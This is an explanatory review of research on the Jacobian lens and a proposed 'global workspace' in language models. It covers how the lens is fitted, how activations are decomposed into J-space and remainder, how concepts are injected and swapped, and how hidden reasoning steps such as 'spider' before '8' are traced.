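Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation and fitted lenses of his own. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B fitted on 25 prompts. Fitting a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 processors. That lens did reasonably well on his tests, though he says he didn't check it very hard. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared fits on 1 to 1,000 prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both images and text. A difference between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt, and the pattern at 100 prompts closely resembled the one at 1,000. The comparison concerns how the geometry of the lens vectors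 changes from layer to layer, so it doesn't show that individual readouts are equally stable.

Each model's matrices need to be fitted only once. Reading an activation then takes one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the unembedding.

### Why a regression skips to the answer

The tuned lens also converts intermediate activations with one linear map per layer, but it learns the map and a constant bias by training the readout to match the model's final output. On a prompt that Sonnet 4.5 answered with "red" through the intermediate concept of Mars, the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The tuned lens gave "red" as its top token from layer 38 onwards (layer numbers for Claude models are percentages of the model's depth). "Mars" appeared in some layers, but ranked below "red".

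Nanda explains the difference this way: a regression estimates what the final layer will contain when the current activation represents Mars, including whatever later layers usually compute from it. A derivative estimates what would change if the activation represented Mars very slightly more strongly. This increase is too small to trigger the later computation, so the result reflects what is in the activation now.

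Suppose later layers set the strength of "red" to 0 when the strength of "Mars" is below 0.5, to 1 when it is above 1.5, and to a value that rises linearly in between. "Mars" has strength 0 in half of the contexts and 2 in the other half. A small change in "Mars" then has no effect on "red" in any context, so the average derivative is zero. A regression of "red" on "Mars" has a slope of 0.5, because "red" is 1 whenever "Mars" is 2, and it predicts the answer directly from the intermediate step.

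The argument depends on that flat response. If "red" equals the amount by which "Mars" exceeds 1, the derivative is 0 in half of the contexts and 1 in the other half. The average is 0.5, the same as the slope of the regression, so both methods skip ahead. A derivative includes effects that pass through later layers, and Query Lens uses it to capture them. It excludes only effects that switch on and off instead of varying with the concept's strength.

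Stein's lemma implies that when an input follows a normal distribution, the average derivative of a function equals the slope of its best least-squares linear fit. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses the lemma to interpret the Jacobian lens as a linear approximation of the model's average future output, built from many local approximations. If the lemma applied exactly, averaging Jacobians would be another way of computing a regression, and Nanda's contrast would disappear.

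Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from normally distributed, since a few entries are often orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues, who use the same lemma to motivate a variant of the lens, note that the output depends on the rest of the context as well as the activation being read. A regression on the activation also includes the effects of anything in the context that tends to accompany it, whereas a derivative holds the rest of the context fixed. The practical advantage of the Jacobian lens therefore depends on how real activations violate the lemma's assumptions, and nobody has derived how large that advantage should be.

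The tuned lens has a separate problem in early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its linear map was close to the identity, and nearly all of its improvement over the logit lens came from the bias, which is the same for every input.

### Splitting an activation into two parts

A ranked list shows which tokens an activation favours, but not how much of the activation they account for. It also tends to contain near-duplicates, because related words have similar J-lens vectors. To divide the activation itself, Gurnee and colleagues approximate it with a small number of J-lens vectors.

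The J-lens vectors outnumber the entries of the residual stream and typically span the whole space, so many combinations would reproduce any activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow at most k vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) describes a standard procedure for finding such a combination:

1. Treat the whole activation as the remainder.
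2. Find the J-lens vector that has the largest dot product with the remainder, and add it to the selection.
3. Choose new non-negative coefficients for all the selected vectors, so that their sum comes as close as possible to the activation. Subtract this sum from the activation to get the new remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selection contains k vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, a faster variant of this procedure that adjusts the coefficients by a gradient step instead of solving for them in full. Both procedures only approximate the best combination, because there are too many possible sets of 25 tokens to compare them all. The sum of the selected vectors is the J-space component of the activation.

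A small example has three vectors of length 1, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (2, 1.5).

| k | Selection | J-space component | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 C | (1.44, 1.92) | (0.56, −0.42) |
| 2 | 1.875 C + 0.875 A | (2, 1.5) | (0, 0) |

With one vector allowed, A's contribution is in the remainder, which still has a dot product of 0.56 with A. Allowing a second vector moves that contribution to the J-space component and changes the coefficient of C from 2.4 to 1.875. The remainder is therefore whatever the first k vectors didn't capture, which can include nameable concepts that a larger k would have captured. Researchers who find an effect in the remainder have to rule out these concepts as the cause before attributing the effect to something that isn't nameable.

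Geometrically, the non-negative combinations of any k chosen vectors fill a cone with its tip at zero. The J-space is the union of all such cones, one for each possible choice. It is not a subspace, because the sum of two points in it may need more than k vectors. Nor does it extend in both directions. The activation (−1, −1) points away from A, B and C alike, so its nearest point in the J-space is zero and all of it is remainder. (Some authors use the term more loosely. Murphy and Brostow apply it to the arrangement of the J-lens vectors themselves.)

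The decomposition produces a flat list of concepts. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear in it with nothing to indicate how they are related. *A Bag of Concepts?* used probes, including nonlinear ones, to test whether the J-space of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.6-27B records which concept fills which role. The probes identified the roles no better from the J-space than from a random subspace of the same size, and in several comparisons the random subspace did better. At one layer of the Gemma model, the accuracies were 0.323 and 0.322. If these models represent roles, they seem to do so somewhere the decomposition doesn't capture.

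### How many vectors and how much variance

The choice of 25 comes from a comparison with random directions. Any large set of directions will contain some that match a given activation by chance. Among 50,000 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the best match explains about 2% of a random activation's variance, and a selection of 25 explains much more. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran the same decomposition with an equally large set of random directions. They define an activation's occupancy as the number of vectors beyond which another J-lens vector improves the approximation less than another random direction does.

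In Sonnet 4.5, occupancy was near zero in the first third of the layers and then rose to a median of about 25, though it varied considerably between contexts. With this median number of vectors, the J-lens vectors explained more variance than the random ones at every layer tested, but never by more than 10 percentage points. This difference is lower than the total share of variance that the selected J-lens vectors explain, because it excludes the share that random vectors would explain.

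Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction's share of the variance can't be inferred from how strongly the average Jacobian transmits it. In the two-context example, the average transmits the first entry of the activation most strongly. If that entry varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with a standard deviation of 1, the first entry accounts for 1% of the variance. Swapping the two standard deviations raises its share to 99% without changing the Jacobian. Their theory is compatible with a low share but doesn't predict one.

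High variance can also cause a sparse dictionary to assign too many features to an idle direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a network in which the highest-variance direction at one site was idle after the first token, much like the two directions in GPT-2. A dictionary trained to reconstruct the activations assigned 593 features to that direction, while a version trained end to end assigned two.

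Sparse autoencoder features give another estimate of how much lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues passed each feature's direction through the lens and measured whether the resulting scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One feature for numerical limits gave high scores to "limit" in several forms and languages, including in passages where the model was not about to write that word. Features for the loop variable in a piece of code, or for the first digit of a page range in a citation, produced unrelated tokens. After excluding features that simply trigger the next word, the researchers found that at most about 15% of the dictionary passed the concentration threshold at any layer. This percentage is rough because sparse autoencoders split concepts somewhat arbitrarily. But the features outside the J-space were mostly grammatical or bookkeeping features, as one would expect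 if the lens separates nameable concepts from automatic processing.

The top 25 lens vectors can reflect far fewer than 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words and counted how many of the words were among the top 25 lens tokens at each comma, taking the best rank across the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present, and only one or two at any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the entire list was present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. After "shark" alone, the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When a list of animals changed to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals. The model appears to represent the category, and the lens shows many of its members because it can only display single words.

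### Swapping two coordinates

J-lens vectors can also serve to change an activation. The swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts and leaves the rest alone. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the source and the target token. The coordinates c of the activation are the amounts of the two vectors that best reproduce it, which the pseudoinverse of V computes. If s(c) is the same pair in reverse order, the new activation is

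h + V(s(c) − c)

Suppose the source vector is (1, 0, 0), the target vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). The coordinates are c = (3, 1), because 3 times the source vector plus 1 times the target vector gives (3.6, 0.8, 0). Swapping them to (1, 3) gives (2.8, 2.4, 0), so the new activation is (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third entry stays at 5 because its axis is perpendicular to both vectors.

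The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors overlap. Their dot products with the original activation are 3.6 and 2.8, so a reader using only the dot products would conclude that the two concepts are almost equally active, although the activation contains three times as much of the source vector as of the other.

The swap adds the difference between the target and source vectors, multiplied by the difference between the two coordinates. Here that is 2 × (−0.4, 0.8, 0). The size of the intervention depends on the activation. If the source concept is barely present, the coordinates are nearly equal and the swap changes almost nothing, so it can fail even when the model's reasoning depends on the concept. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes multiply the exchanged coordinates by a factor such as 2 for a stronger effect. The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two vectors fixed,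 but it also changes the scores of other tokens whose vectors overlap with them. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" will presumably change the scores of "Spain" and "France" too.

Errors in the lens matter more when dividing an activation than when reading it, as Nanda points out. Averaging Jacobians gives a noisy estimate of the direction that the model uses for a concept. If a J-lens vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that direction, the concept will still rank high in the readout. But removing the J-lens vector from the activation leaves 36% of the concept's strength in place. Subtracting more of the vector to compensate also subtracts more of its erroneous part.

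### The workspace layers

The readouts are more meaningful at some depths than at others. Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and, for each pair of layers, compared the pattern of similarities among the J-lens vectors at one layer with the pattern at the other. The layers fell into an early block covering about a third of the model, a long middle block and a short final one. They call the middle block, from about layer 38 to layer 92, the workspace. Four other statistics also change at roughly the boundaries between these blocks.

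| Measure | Early layers | Workspace layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top lens tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly increasing | Steeply increasing |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near zero | High | Falling |
| Persistence of the top token at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falling towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors span | Small | Large | Larger still |

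Excess kurtosis measures how far the extremes of a distribution stand out. It is near zero when the lens's token scores look like random noise and high when a few tokens score well above the rest. Persistence compares the top token at one position with the top token a few positions later, using shuffled positions as the chance level. Together, the measures show a middle band of layers where the lens picks out a few tokens that stay active across several words and mostly aren't the next word. In the last layers, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token.

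The network's weights also act differently on J-lens vectors in this band. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of equal length to the next MLP. In the early layers, its response to J-lens vectors was about as large as its response to random directions, but in the workspace it was up to about ten times as large. The response to directions written by individual neurons stayed near the random level throughout. These ratios are only a rough guide, because an MLP never receives a single direction on its own in normal operation. They also identified the 1% of workspace attention heads that most strongly and faithfully copy J-lens vectors between positions. Switching these heads off left 67% of the top 25 lens tokens in place at the most affected layers, compared with 86% for randomly chosen heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the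 random heads.

Sampling only 25 layers makes the transitions in Sonnet 4.5 look sharper than they are, and Gurnee and colleagues saw more gradual ones in other models. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda found similar blocks but counted four or five overlapping bands, two or three of them within the workspace. The figures of 38 and 92 come from one model, so anyone fitting a lens to another has to find the boundaries again.

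### Whether the early layers are empty

All of these measures except the neuron baseline depend on the lens. The early readouts may therefore be blank because the early layers contain no content that the model could put into words, or because they contain such content but the lens can't read it.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a boundary without using the lens by giving Sonnet 4.5 ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors, varying the proportions from all of one to all of the other. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed countries.

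In the early layers, the activation's position on this line followed the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, the activation stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. Even with a balanced mixture, the middle-layer activations for individual sentences mostly lay at one end or the other. The J-space part of the activation settled slightly earlier than the rest.

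This result shows that something in the model changes at around the depth where lens readouts become meaningful. It is weaker evidence for a boundary at exactly layer 38, because the range of mixtures that produced an intermediate result shrank steeply from about layer 21 to layer 42. Activations in the earlier layers moved smoothly from one country to the other, so those layers also distinguished the two. When the input was a single country, its name started to appear in the lens after only a few layers, well before the workspace begins.

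Other findings also suggest that the lens is part of the problem. In the early layers, the J-lens vectors of the entire vocabulary lie close to a small subspace, so the lens can barely distinguish tokens, whatever the activation contains. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* proposes that the early failure comes from approximation bias, the error in replacing a nonlinear function with a single linear map. An early layer has more nonlinear processing ahead of it, so the error may well be larger there.

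The early vectors still have some structure. Murphy and Brostow fitted lenses to 23 open language models from five families and compared how the models arrange 1,456 common words. On a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0 and identical ones score 1, models from different families scored 0.50 in the first block and 0.78 near the end. With the word labels shuffled, the score was 0.002. But the unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64, and every J-lens vector starts out as an unembedding vector. The early agreement may therefore be a remnant of the vocabulary's geometry, degraded by the averaged Jacobian, rather than a sign of early concepts.

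Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether abstract concepts are absent from the first third of a model or the lens fails to detect them. The logit lens and the tuned lens also produce nothing meaningful at these depths, and abstract concepts plausibly take several layers of processing to form. But a lens whose vectors barely differ from one another would give blank readouts whether or not the concepts were present, so a concept's absence from these readouts gives little reason to conclude that it is absent from the model's early layers.

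## Which part of a concept's representation lets the model report it

A J-lens vector leads, on average, to a particular word, but this doesn't establish that a model uses the vector when someone asks what it has in mind. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it does with two tasks. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a concept itself, and in the other, the researchers added a concept to its activations. They then divided the concepts' representations into parts inside and outside the J-space and compared how much each part affected the answers.

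### Naming a chosen item

In the first task, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, countries or animals, and then name it in one word. They applied the lens at the colon just before the answer. In the sports example, "Soccer" ranked high in the last workspace layer, and the model gave that answer. The researchers also compared how the lens and the model's output scores ranked ten candidate answers per category. The two rankings usually agreed well, and they agreed more towards the end of the workspace, where the lens comes closer to reading out the next word.

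Swapping the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors at every token position changed the answer to "Rugby". In a larger version of the test, Gurnee and colleagues picked the new item at random from the same category, excluding the model's ten most likely answers. The swap still moved the new item towards the top of the ranking. But the "Rugby" vector raises the score of "Rugby" by definition, so the swap may have changed the item the model had chosen, or it may only have pushed the model to say a different word.

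In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a further experiment in which the model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The model was then told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept in the late workspace, roughly layers 75 to 92, made the model less likely to say the word under both instructions. Removing it in the early workspace, roughly layers 38 to 54, hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but made it say that country about five times as often when told to name a different one. If the early vector only made the model more likely to say "France", removing it should have made the word easier to avoid. The model apparently needs the early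 vector to identify which word to avoid and the late vector to say it.

### Reporting an injected concept

In the second task, the user tells the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations and asks what, if anything, it detects. When Gurnee and colleagues began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", although they had injected nothing. The lens had already listed "elephant" near the top at the comma after "If so" in the user's message. This suggested that the model was answering with whatever its J-space had contained while it read the question.

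To test this, the researchers added a single J-lens vector to the activations across the user's message and sampled the reply again. They tried 100 concepts at a range of strengths, and the model named the injected concept in most trials. They measured which word appeared at the point where the reply names the thought, so the test doesn't show whether the model can tell an injected concept from one that arose normally. The "elephant" reply suggests it can't always.

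Injecting "lightning" did not make the word appear earlier in the reply. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the vector makes a concept available for the model to report, without pushing the model to say the word regardless of context. The result suggests this, but a general push towards "lightning" could look much the same. Almost any noun fits where the model names its thought, but elsewhere grammar makes "lightning" so unlikely that even a large increase in its probability might go unnoticed.

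### Dividing a concept vector

The success of J-lens vectors doesn't rule out that other directions representing the same concept would work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without using the lens:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about soccer", record the activation just before its reply, and subtract the average activation for 100 other concepts.
2. Approximate the result with a non-negative combination of 16 J-lens vectors. This combination is the J-space component, and the rest of the vector is the remainder.
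3. Repeat both tasks with each part in place of the J-lens vectors, scaling every change to the same magnitude.

The J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance, but it had most of the effect on reports.

| What the researchers changed | Swap: new item among the top five answers | Injection: model names the concept |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | In most trials |
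| J-space component | 59% | Nearly as often |
| Remainder | 5% | Rarely, even at several times the strength |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% | Almost never |

The component may do worse than the pure vectors in the swap test because it mixes 16 of them, and some presumably stand for related words instead of the item itself.

The swap test scales both parts to the same magnitude, which favours the component. The component accounts for 6.5% of the variance, so it normally has only about a quarter of the full vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%. The injection test partly makes up for this, since the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

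### What the clamp rules out

The remainder's 5% success rate could reflect an independent route to the answer or an indirect one through the J-space. For example, if the researchers add the remainder for "rugby" at an early workspace layer, a later layer might use it to compute the "Rugby" J-lens vector and add that vector to the residual stream. The model would then use that vector to answer.

To block this route, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation's coordinates along the relevant J-lens vectors in an unmodified run. They then repeated the run with the remainder in place, holding these coordinates at their recorded values at every position and layer while leaving the rest of the activation free to change. If the remainder also affected reports by another route, some effect would have remained. The effect disappeared in the swap test and almost disappeared in the injection test,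 so they conclude that the remainder affects reports only by bringing the concept back into the J-space.

The clamp may also block more than that route. Near the end of the model, J-lens vectors almost coincide with the rows of the unembedding, so an activation's projection onto the "Rugby" vector is nearly the output score for "Rugby". Holding that projection fixed in those layers would keep the model from saying "Rugby" however the earlier layers had carried the information. Clamping only the early and middle workspace layers would be a more informative test. The same split applied to unspoken reasoning steps largely avoids this problem, because the researchers clamp one word and measure another.

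### How much of the result is built in

The lens is defined by the effects of activations on output tokens, so some link to verbal report is expected "by construction", as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. When a J-lens vector changes the word the model outputs, this confirms that the averaged first-order approximation still works for large changes on real prompts, but it is weak evidence that the vector belongs to a special system for report.

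The independent concept vectors partly answer this objection, because Gurnee and colleagues took them from the model's activations without regard to their effect on the output. The larger part of each vector could therefore have driven reports as effectively as the smaller part, but it did not.

But the lens still determines how each vector is divided, and that division alone would lead us to expect a low success rate for the remainder. A least-squares fit leaves a remainder perpendicular to every J-lens vector it uses. In the earlier example, the selected vector was (0.6, 0.8) and the remainder was (0.56, −0.42), so their dot product is zero. If "Rugby" is among the 16 selected vectors, the remainder of the rugby concept therefore has almost no average first-order effect on the score for "Rugby". The effect may not be exactly zero, because gradient pursuit only approximates the best fit.

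The experiment adds to this prediction because an average over many contexts reveals little about the effect of a large change on one prompt. The remainder could have produced the answer through nonlinear steps that the average misses. It seldom did, and the clamp results suggest that even those few successes depended on J-lens directions.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, raise a related concern in the invited commentary. They consider the evidence strong that some representations are available for report and flexible use. But they point out that a lens selecting vectors for their effect on later words should be expected to find influential ones, even if each vector works through a separate mechanism. Some attention heads preferentially relay J-space content, which hints at a shared mechanism, but the commentators find this evidence inconclusive.

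As with the line lengths, whether a name for a property enters the J-space depends on what the model is asked to do. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the lens at any position in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and adjective-related tokens appeared in the lens at three positions.

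The 6–7% figure was measured on concept vectors from prompts that ask the model to talk about the concept, which is when a reportable form of it is most likely to be present. The same concept might divide differently while the model is doing something else. A concept without a single-token name, such as "prompt injection", could also fall largely into the remainder.

### A different split in Llama-3.3-70B

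In the forum post *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, Viswanath (2026) tried a similar experiment on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. The concept vectors were built in much the same way, for words such as "elephants", "secrecy" and "loneliness". Viswanath asked the model whether it recognised an injected thought, and also read the activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a separate system trained to describe activations in text from which they can be reconstructed.

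Viswanath ranked the directions of the averaged Jacobian by strength and projected each concept vector onto the r-dimensional subspace spanned by the top r. In the Anthropic experiment, Gurnee and colleagues instead used a combination of 16 word vectors. With r = 200, Viswanath's J part held 6.1% of a concept vector's variance, which Viswanath took as a replication of the figure for Claude. The two figures measure different things, so the match is weak support for either.

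An initial test with six concepts and r = 200 seemed to show that the model detected the J part more readily than the remainder. With 16 concepts, the result reversed, and the model named the remainder about half the time but never the J part. Viswanath then tried other values of r. Viswanath also changed the outcome measure from the probability of answering "yes" to whether the model named the concept, because random directions inside the J subspace had produced more "yes" responses than real concepts. At r = 2,000, the model named the J part in 80% of trials and the remainder in none, while the NLA named both every time. At higher values of r, the model named the J part less often.

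Choosing the rank and the measure after seeing the results makes the contrast between 80% and zero much less convincing. The J part at this rank is also not very selective. It held about 30% of the concept vectors' variance, while a random 2,000-dimensional subspace of Llama-3.3-70B's 8,192-dimensional activations would capture about 24% of a random vector. In a comment addressed to Gurnee, Viswanath notes that reportability changed smoothly with rank and asks how to choose the rank.

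Viswanath also combined the J part of one concept with the remainder of another. The model named a concept in three of 12 trials, and each time it was the one from the J part. This agrees with the main result, but if both parts were equally reportable, all three would still come from the J part by chance one time in eight.

The remainder strongly affected the output. Across 32 trials with different ranks and strengths, injecting it into neutral text raised the log probability of the concept's word by an average of 13.7 to 21.1 nats. An increase of 13.7 nats makes the word almost 900,000 times as likely. But the model never named the concept when asked about an injected thought, and in the examples Viswanath gives, it denied that there was one.

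Viswanath concludes that the model can be influenced by content it cannot report. The model's denials are consistent with this, but also with a simpler explanation. A direction that makes a word this much more likely in neutral text is close to what the J-lens is meant to find, so the rank-based split probably left much of the word's J-lens vector in the remainder. The question's wording may explain why the model still didn't say the word. If the model begins its reply by denying any injected thought, it may never reach the point where it would name one, which is where Gurnee and colleagues measured the word. Testing the remainder from their sparse split on Llama with a fixed opening to the reply, and then clamping the J-lens coordinates, would help separate the two explanations.

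## Finding and changing the unspoken steps of a model's reasoning

In the verbal report experiments, the researchers changed a concept and then checked whether the model said its name, so part of the effect was built into the test. Reasoning allows a stricter test, because the researchers can change one concept and measure a different word.

### One hidden step

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens listed it at intermediate layers. The model's top answer was "8".

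Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" coordinates at every token position and let the remaining layers run. The top answer changed to "6", as one would expect if later layers look up the number of legs of whichever animal the activation represents. If no later layer had used the "spider" coordinate, the answer would have stayed at 8. If the swap had merely pushed the model towards the word "ant", that word should have become more likely instead.

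They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing the replacement at random from the same category as the hidden concept. A trial counted as a success only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top token. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### Whether the vector already contains the answer

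A swap could also succeed without the model looking up how many legs the animal has. Spiders and the number eight often occur together, so the J-lens vector for "spider" might overlap with the vector for "8", and the "ant" vector with "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then directly swap part of the answer too.

Suppose the "spider" vector contains 0.3 units of "8", the "ant" vector contains 0.3 units of "6", and the vectors don't otherwise overlap. An activation with 3 units of "spider" then contains 0.9 units of "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" replaces these with 0.9 units of "6". Swapping "8" for "6" directly makes the same replacement, because the calculated "8" coordinate includes the 0.9 units that came with "spider". If the hidden answer caused the whole effect, the two swaps should work equally well at every layer.

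If the model really computes in two steps, swapping the animal should work only before the model has looked up the number of legs, and swapping the number should work mainly afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps over different ranges of layers and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. They conclude that the model represents and uses the intermediate concept before it computes the answer.

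In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers a subtler alternative, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might have a general direction for "Frenchness". Adding a direction for countries to it would give France, and adding one for capitals would give Paris. The model could then work out in parallel that champagne is French and that the question asks for a capital, without first identifying France. Swapping "France" for another country would still change the model's answer, because it would change the shared "Frenchness" direction.

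Nanda argues that the depth comparison also counts against this explanation. If "France" and "Paris" worked through the same general direction, swapping either should work about equally well, but in the workspace layers the intermediate swap was clearly more effective. This is good evidence for the prompts as a whole, but it doesn't show that every successful swap changed a separate step. In Nanda's own tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked better, which he attributes to easy prompts with closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

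### Three sums in order

Arithmetic makes it easier to separate a step from the answer, because the effect of changing an intermediate number can be calculated exactly. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answered with 49. The intermediate values are 21 and 42. All three numbers were absent from the lens in roughly the first third of the model, then rose in the rankings together before separating around layer 71.

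To check whether the model used these values at the depths where they appeared, the researchers ran a form of activation patching that doesn't involve the lens. They averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first sum was another value, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. They did the same for 42 and 49 and looked for layers where the output switched to the answer implied by the new value.

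| Value | Reaches first place in the lens | Patching it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Around layer 71 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | About eight layers later | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | In the final layers | Only in the last few layers |

Patching the first sum had no effect at earlier or later layers. Presumably the model overwrites an early change when it computes the sum from the prompt, and a late change comes after the model has already done the multiplication. Nanda considers the agreement between the two methods strong evidence, since an artefact of the lens would probably not also appear in averages computed without it. He adds that the boundaries may be less sharp than they look, because the researchers sampled only some of the layers.

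The researchers also swapped numbers in Sonnet 4.5 on the same sum. Because of the replacement they chose, this is the clearest test of whether a vector itself contains an answer.

| Swap | Answer implied by the remaining steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
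| 17 or 4 for another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |
| 7 for another number | Depends on the number | Implied answer rises, but 49 stays on top |

The same vector for 63 led to 133 in one position in the calculation and 70 in the other, so it cannot simply have carried an answer with it. Later layers must have multiplied the number in the first case and only added to it in the second.

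The table also shows that the lens misses much of the calculation. The model seems to have combined "times 2" into a single operation, which the lens displays as "doubled", and the number 2 never appears separately. Swapping 17 or 4 had no effect, which suggests that the model adds them outside the J-space and only the result enters it. The partial effect of swapping 7 may have a similar cause, since the vocabulary has no single token for "add seven". When Gurnee and colleagues drew an attribution graph of the calculation with J-lens vectors as its nodes, most of the influence on the output passed through activity that those vectors did not capture.

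### Plans and strategies

The hidden step can also be a plan for a later word. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens listed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". There is no obvious reason why a vector that only promoted the word "light" would promote "morning" first. Nanda infers that the model works backwards from the planned rhyme to a word that could lead up to it.

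In another test, the prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, then answer with one letter. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the lens listed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that fitted the outcome was prominent in the lens output. Swapping the contents the lens had identified between the two versions reversed the choice in both directions. Nanda finds this example particularly convincing because he sees no reason for a full stop to carry the chosen strategy unless later computation uses it.

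When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" before the model answered with the Chinese word for "big". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This supports the idea that the model finds the opposite in a form shared between languages and then translates it. It's weaker evidence that the model prefers English. Nanda points out that English and Chinese vectors for the same word probably overlap, and that English words may rank higher because their unembedding vectors are longer.

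### Splitting an intermediate concept

As in the verbal report experiments, Gurnee and colleagues also tested representations they had built without the lens. Here, they built a probe for each hidden concept. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. Averaging over varied clues and questions removes much of what is specific to any one prompt or answer and leaves what the prompts share.

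They split each probe into a J-space component, which combines up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically explained 10–15% of the probe's variance. They then swapped one concept for another on 90 two-step prompts, using either the J-space component or the remainder alone.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
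| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The component works as well as the J-lens vectors here, although it did noticeably worse than they did in the verbal report test. The remainder is also far more effective than in that test, where it succeeded in only 5% of trials. Most of its effect disappears under the clamp, which suggests that later layers use the remainder to rebuild the concept in the J-space and continue the reasoning from there.

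The clamp is less likely to have directly suppressed the answer here than in the verbal report test, because the researchers clamped one concept and measured a different word. It may still have suppressed the answer in some trials, because they clamped all the tokens in the probe's J-space component as well as the concept's name. If the component for China included "Beijing", the clamp would directly suppress the answer to a question about China's capital. Comparing the clamped tokens with the answers would show how often this happened.

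### One vector for several questions

If later layers read a concept from a common direction, the same swap should work for any question. Nanda gives a reason to expect such a direction. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other associated facts before later text determines which of them it will need. Representing "basketball" the same way each time makes it available to any later computation. A concept that only one part of the network produces and only one other part uses wouldn't need a common direction.

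Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. They extended the test to sixteen functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items, which gives twelve swaps per function and 192 trials. They tested each item's vector on only the four functions in its own category.

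The swap succeeded in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none. Month and animal swaps together succeeded in 34 of 96, with months doing better. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original item, though the intended answer often appeared lower in the ranking. The result supports a shared direction for countries, but the evidence is much weaker for the other categories.

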